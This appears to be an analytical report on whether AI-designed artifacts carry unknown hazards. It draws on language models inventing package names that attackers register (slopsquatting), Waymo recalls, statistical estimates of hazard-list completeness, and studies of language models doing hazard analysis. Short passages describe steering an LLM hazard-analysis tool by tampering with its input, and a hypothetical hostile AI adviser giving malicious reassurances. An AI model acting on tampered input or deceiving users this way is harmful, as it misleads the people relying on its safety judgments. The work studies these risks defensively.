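In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and collected 205,474 different names of software packages that the models had made up. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries. These models made up between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned, and the one model with downloadable weights was also within that range. All five models had 104 made-up names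 in common.

Attackers seem to have made limited use of invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, someone registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If common names were no more likely to be registered than rare ones, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered package, though not necessarily a harmful one. But an attacker would choose common names. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had also hosted malware before the registries removed it.

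Churilov also accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed online for six months. The published names were not registered noticeably more often than the others, but the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The newest of the five models came out in March 2026. Systems that look up a package before recommending it may do better.

The hazard lists already had entries for similar attacks. A 2016 thesis by Nikolai Tschacher examined typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular packages. The Common Weakness Enumeration has a general entry for programs that bring in code from an untrusted source. An analyst who knew about these entries could have asked what happens when someone installs a package under the wrong name. But nothing in them would have suggested that a programming tool would make up plausible package names, or that several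 companies' tools would make up the same ones.

The lists covered this problem fairly quickly. Security researchers demonstrated it in 2023, and the security organization OWASP included an example that year in its list of risks for software built on language models. By April 2025 the attack had a name, slopsquatting, which *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Protection has been slower. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, but when Churilov reported the shared names in April 2026, PyPI's security team found that an outsider could still register 41 of them.

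One defense is to reject any package that is not in the registry. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to do this while the model is still writing. But this check seems to offer little protection, because strangers can add to the registry, and a name passes as soon as an attacker registers it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a programmer's own computer and found that half of the suspicious names were already registered, as poor imitations of well-known packages.

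Something similar happened in biology, where screening based on known dangerous sequences missed some AI-redesigned proteins, and researchers then improved the screening.

The package case supports a modified version of premise 3. The programs were ordinary, but the hazard was new because it came from a kind of mistake that human programmers seldom make. AI designers may therefore produce unfamiliar hazards even in familiar kinds of artifact. People noticed this hazard before it did much known damage, and a wrong package name is easy to understand once someone points it out.

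### Unexplained designs and unknown hazards

Not understanding a design is different from not knowing what it might do, though people who worry about AI-designed artifacts sometimes treat the two as the same. No one can fully explain the layout of the Princeton chips, but their known hazards are those of any wireless chip. Chemists understood the mechanism of chlorofluorocarbons, by contrast, but did not know about their hazard.

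Doctors knew about one of aspirin's hazards before anyone could explain how the drug works, and learned of another afterward. They had prescribed it for about 70 years when John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971, and had long known that it could make the stomach bleed. Its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, became clear only around 1980.

People could not easily explain why one arrangement of the antenna, the chips or the detectors was better than another, but they knew the laws that determine how any arrangement behaves. They could therefore use a simulator to predict correctly how a design would behave without understanding why it worked. A design would be much more worrying if it relied on an effect that was missing from both people's understanding and the simulator.

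In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to make a circuit that could tell two tones apart, and tested each candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The winning circuit included a few cells that would have looked useless on an ordinary circuit diagram because they had no connection to the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when Thompson disabled them. They apparently affected their neighbors through some physical property of the chip that circuit designers normally ignore.

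The circuit was harmless because a small chip running on a few volts can't do much, however its cells behave. A design that worked in the same unexplained way would be more dangerous in a chemical reactor. An unexplained design is probably safe to try when people understand its energy, materials and connections to the outside world well enough to know it couldn't do much harm. An antenna easily meets this condition, but a new organism or a new airborne chemical would not.

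### What the record implies about stronger designers

So far, the record gives premise 3 little support. None of the physical designs relies on a newly discovered phenomenon, and none is known to have had a hazard that was missing from the relevant catalogs.

But the record is short. Only a few of the physical designs described here have clearly run in the real world, among them Thompson's circuit, the antenna, the Princeton chips, the Chinese experiment and LIGO's controller. Even if ten such designs were picked at random from all AI designs and none had an unknown hazard, up to about a quarter of all AI designs could still have one, at 95 percent confidence. The antennas flew for 100 days, but a hazard can go unnoticed for decades, as it did with refrigerators.

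The sample is also biased toward fields where surprises are unlikely. Krenn and colleagues say their approach works where there are a huge number of possible designs, a clear way to score them, and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. If a field has a reliable simulator, people already know its laws well. The effects of new materials or organisms are much harder to simulate, so an AI system that designs them would have to experiment on the real thing, as Thompson's program did, and could stumble on effects nobody has described.

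People have also been leaving more of the design to the computer. NASA's engineers chose the basic form of their antenna and let the program decide how to bend the wire. Krenn and colleagues supplied the parts and let the program arrange them. Architect Labs supplied test programs, and the agents chose the design principle, interaction nets. They took it from the published literature, which is somewhat reassuring because people had already had 36 years to think about it. A much stronger designer might find a principle of its own, and we can't learn much from these cases about what would happen then.

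## Building a hazard list before wide use

A new design has no operating experience, but its makers can create some before wide use. They can run it in a simulator, build prototypes, and then let a few people use it, recording whatever goes wrong. Premise 4 holds against this reply only if the hazard list would take too long to build, or if the failures needed to build it would do too much harm.

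### Staged testing

Engineers usually run the cheapest and least dangerous tests first. For example, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo (2020), describes in a safety report how it tries each new version of its driving software in simulation, then on a private track, and then in a few cars on public roads before sending it to the whole fleet. By the time of the report, the company had driven about 15 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on public roads.

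Each stage of testing can reveal hazards that the previous one could not. Waymo's simulator covered about 20 million miles a day and could create thousands of versions of one awkward left turn by changing the speed of the oncoming cars. But a simulator contains only the effects that programmers put into it. On the track, the company used real cars and staged unusual events, such as people jumping out of canvas bags and skateboarders lying on their boards. The staff still had to think of those events, and on public roads people also do things the staff didn't think of.

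A small release also limits the damage. If a product injures one user in 1,000, a release to five million people injures about 5,000 of them, while a trial with 500 people will probably injure one or none. But the trial has about a 61 percent chance of injuring nobody, and then the testers learn nothing about the hazard.

### Estimating what the list still lacks

Before widening a release, testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how incomplete their hazard list is. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures, and 12 kinds of failure have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6 percent.

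If we pick one of the 200 failures at random and pretend that it happened last, it would have been a surprise only if it was the only one of its kind. That is true of 12 of them, so the chance that the next real failure will be of a new kind is about 12 in 200, or 6%.

The 6 percent might be one fairly common kind of failure that the testers happened not to see, or a thousand very rare ones. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the missing kinds could include the worst.

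Ecologists use the same mathematics to estimate how many species they have yet to find. Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018). A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program, and a species might be a part of that program that an input reaches. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 50 species have turned up only once, the chance that the next input finds a new one is about 1 in 20,000.

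*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this figure is also an upper limit on the chance of an error when testing has found none. An input that exposed an error would count as a new species, so errors cannot be more common than new species. Testers can also extrapolate how far the risk would fall with more testing.

The method is attractive because it needs no theory of how the program might fail. But the 1 in 20,000 figure applies only to inputs like the fuzzer's. Ordinary users may send inputs that the fuzzer rarely produces, and attackers choose theirs deliberately. If engineers had tested Ariane 5's guidance software with data from Ariane 4 flights, they would have obtained a reassuring figure that applied only to Ariane 4's flight conditions.

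### Trials without a failure

Testers who see no failures in *n* trials can use the rule of three to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when *p* times *n* reaches about 3. Showing that something fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

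This much testing is manageable for a kitchen appliance, because 10,000 testers who each use it once a day would finish in 300 days. It is harder for cars. American drivers have roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so a robotaxi company would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. Waymo drove a twelfth of that in its first decade on public roads. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's in November 2026, would need about 16 months if each car drove 40,000 miles a year, but a release of that size is already wide use.

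Testers can also combine the two methods. Suppose the 200 failures in the earlier example happened over a million trips. Testers saw 12 kinds only once, so about 12 trips in every million will probably produce a failure of a new kind. If the company expands to 100,000 trips a day, it should expect more than one such failure a day at first, even though its list covers 94 percent of failures.

All these calculations assume that later use will resemble the tests, and this assumption is the most likely to make the results misleading. Boeing could learn little about battery cells in an airplane from the thousands of industrial cells that had never failed. The calculations also assume that the trials are independent, the design stays the same and somebody notices each failure.

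People can easily undermine the last assumption without meaning to. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently. A tester relying on the dashboard would see fewer failures every month, while customers had as much trouble as before.

### Waymo's recalls

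Waymo's 2020 report lists 47 things the company's cars must be able to do. The US government recommended 28 of them, and Waymo added the other 19. The list is only part of Waymo's hazard analysis, which has also used FMEA and STPA, but it is detailed enough to compare with six later recalls, which Waymo had to file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Recall | What the cars did | Closest entry in the 2020 list |
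|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | Static obstacles in the car's path |
| December 2025 | Drove off while a school bus was still stopped | School buses |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Unexpected weather, such as a rainstorm |
| July 2026 | Entered construction zones on freeways | Work zones |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Work zones and unexpected road closures |
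| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand | Police directing traffic |

The list clearly covers five of the six cases, all except flooding. In those five, Waymo knew years in advance that the situation would arise, but it learned on the road how its cars could mishandle it.

The school bus recall shows how specific such a lesson can be. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterward, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the software classified them as blocking it. Stopping for a school bus and staying out of its way are both sensible rules, but here they conflicted. An STPA team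 could have asked when the command to move off would be dangerous, but the answer depended on the update, because the old software had not behaved this way.

Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, 2025, and had corrected the software in every affected car by November 17, eight weeks later. Nobody was hurt. The correction did not end the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. But by late January the district had documented 23 incidents and said they had continued after the December recall (Education Week, 2026).

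The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were traveling to and from school. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo put its operations ahead of safety by carrying on week after week. This seems right, because Waymo already had the hazard on its list and an easy way to avoid it, so it did not need to understand the cause before acting.

Waymo responded faster to flooding. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars detected deep water on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and drove in. Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix, but the same day it stopped sending cars to places where they were likely to encounter floods on fast roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

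The freeway problem came back after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April when cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco area on May 18 when cars drove between the cones. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision. California then banned the cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway trips everywhere.

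These events also show how the statistical assumptions can fail. The seven cars of May 18 ran the same software and met the same kind of closure on the same day, so they were hardly independent trials. Because of the August 2025 release, millions of earlier miles were weaker evidence than they seemed of how the cars would behave around a school bus.

Even so, the record counts against premise 4. Most of the incidents that added to Waymo's hazard list hurt nobody. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the 16 collisions with gates and chains caused no injuries, and Waymo had noticed the problem before NHTSA began to investigate. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A product can evidently be fairly safe overall while its hazard list is still incomplete.

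But Waymo had unusual advantages. It owned every car, recorded what each one did, and could change the software or close a road to the whole fleet. A manufacturer that had sold a million machines could do little of this. Waymo also replaced only the driver in a familiar activity whose dangers were well known.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Testers could shorten the process by starting with a better list, and several researchers have tried using language models to write one. Results with older models were mixed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another method on their own, and found weaknesses in both models' work. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic braking system and an electricity management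 system. They judged ChatGPT unreliable without people but thought a carefully designed collaboration could outperform human experts.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave models separate tasks within an STPA, checked the results against analyses by engineers and researchers, and reported high accuracy. A model may do better on one step at a time than on a whole analysis. For HAZOP, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) concludes that the models still need better reasoning and domain-specific training.

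The most detailed comparison with experts concerns cars. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from the car industry's hazard analyses and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Every case starts with the same failure, a car that produces driving force when it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic vary. The models had to describe what could happen and who could be hurt, then rate the risk.

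Given a few worked examples, the models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They did much worse at describing the event, and none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the accident would unfold. They often left out details that affect the danger. In one case, the experts described the car going downhill toward a vehicle 33 meters ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance.

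The models' risk ratings were also poor. Engineers rate how often a situation arises, how badly it could injure someone and how easily the driver could prevent the accident, and a standard table combines these three ratings into an overall one. The best model matched the experts' overall rating 53 percent of the time. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases that they wrongly dismissed as needing no special safety measures from 15 percent to 41 percent. A few fixed rules, with no AI involved, gave better overall ratings than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

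Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better suited to exploring hazards than to deciding which ones matter. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better at both. The tool itself could also go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis program built on a language model, and finds that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, and that the program could email a report before anyone had resolved its errors.

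None of these studies tests whether a model can find a hazard that nobody has recorded. But a model could still help identify hazards when the relevant facts are scattered across different fields. DyPASI's analysts had to search accident databases for carbon dioxide releases, and a model could do this for every substance in a design. It might also find connections that specialists miss, such as the one between refrigerants and early laboratory work on chlorine and ozone.

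### Judging the answers

Wentworth doubts that having an AI suggest the questions would be enough. In the discussion under *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a reader asked what would happen if the user in the fusion generator story asked the AI more broadly whether sharing the plans was a good idea. The reader understood Wentworth's objection to be that if the AI says the generator is safe and explains why, a user who cannot judge the explanation gains nothing from asking.

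Wentworth replied that there were several problems, any of which would be enough. People cannot judge the answer, and they are bad at telling good experts from bad ones outside their own field, so they cannot simply find a better adviser. They can check advice only against what they can measure, which may not be what they care about. Finally, trial and error works only if people can correct their mistakes, and a single piece of malicious advice could make that impossible.

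The last problem requires a hostile AI, so it does not arise in the accidental version of the argument. The others apply to an honest adviser too, but they weaken its reassurances more than its warnings. "Could someone turn this into a bomb?" is a useful question even from an adviser nobody trusts, because physicists can investigate it. People could therefore follow up the adviser's warnings and give its reassurances no weight.

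If an AI raised 500 concerns about a design and each took a day to investigate, the work would take one engineer about two years. A team could share the work, but would probably want to start with the most serious concerns, and the models in the *SAFARI* study ranked risks badly. The team would also remain exposed to any hazard that neither it nor the AI had thought of.

People can sometimes check a warning without understanding the explanation behind it. The medieval lord in Wentworth's gunpowder story could put a pinch of the powder on a fire, stand back, and learn from the flash which adviser to take seriously. A pinch is much less dangerous than a barrel. Small tests like this work for hazards that shrink with the quantity, as many chemical ones do, but not for a contagious organism, because a small sample can grow.

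People could also judge an adviser by its record, for example on old designs whose hazards they already know. But a language model's training data probably covers the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer, so a correct answer would not show that the model could have found the hazard in 1930. A fairer test would use a model trained only on older texts, or hazards that researchers had discovered but not yet published.

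### Delayed and irreversible harm

Staged testing cannot reveal a harm that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. Suppose a product makes all its users ill ten years after they start using it, and its makers start with 100 users and double the number every year. When the first 100 fall ill, the product has about 100,000 users, and nearly all of them have yet to develop the illness. The makers could avoid this by staying at 100 users for ten years, but if the product was harmless, everyone else would have gone without it unnecessarily.

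Wentworth argues that people might not notice a slow threat to humanity, in reply to the objection that dead bodies would attract attention. Lead from gasoline made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and something similar but stronger could do great damage over decades before anyone traced the cause.

Leaded gasoline did give some early warning, however. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making the lead additive. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good reason for a ban. It also warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and recommended further research, but for decades the government left most of that research to the industry that sold the additive.

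Testers can sometimes shorten the wait by measuring an early sign of harm. Lead builds up in the blood before people become ill, so a rising level is a warning. But testers have to know which sign to look for. James Lovelock measured refrigerant gas building up in the air but thought it harmless.

Even a prompt warning does limited good if people cannot undo what they have done. Waymo could take its cars off every freeway within days. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, but the most common one stays in the air for about a century, so much of what people had already released is still there.

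Even a limited release of something that copies itself may be irreversible, so researchers have to do all their testing in containment, where conditions differ most from later use. They can watch for years how an engineered plant affects the few dozen species they put with it in a sealed greenhouse, but they can't test how it would affect the millions of other species outside.
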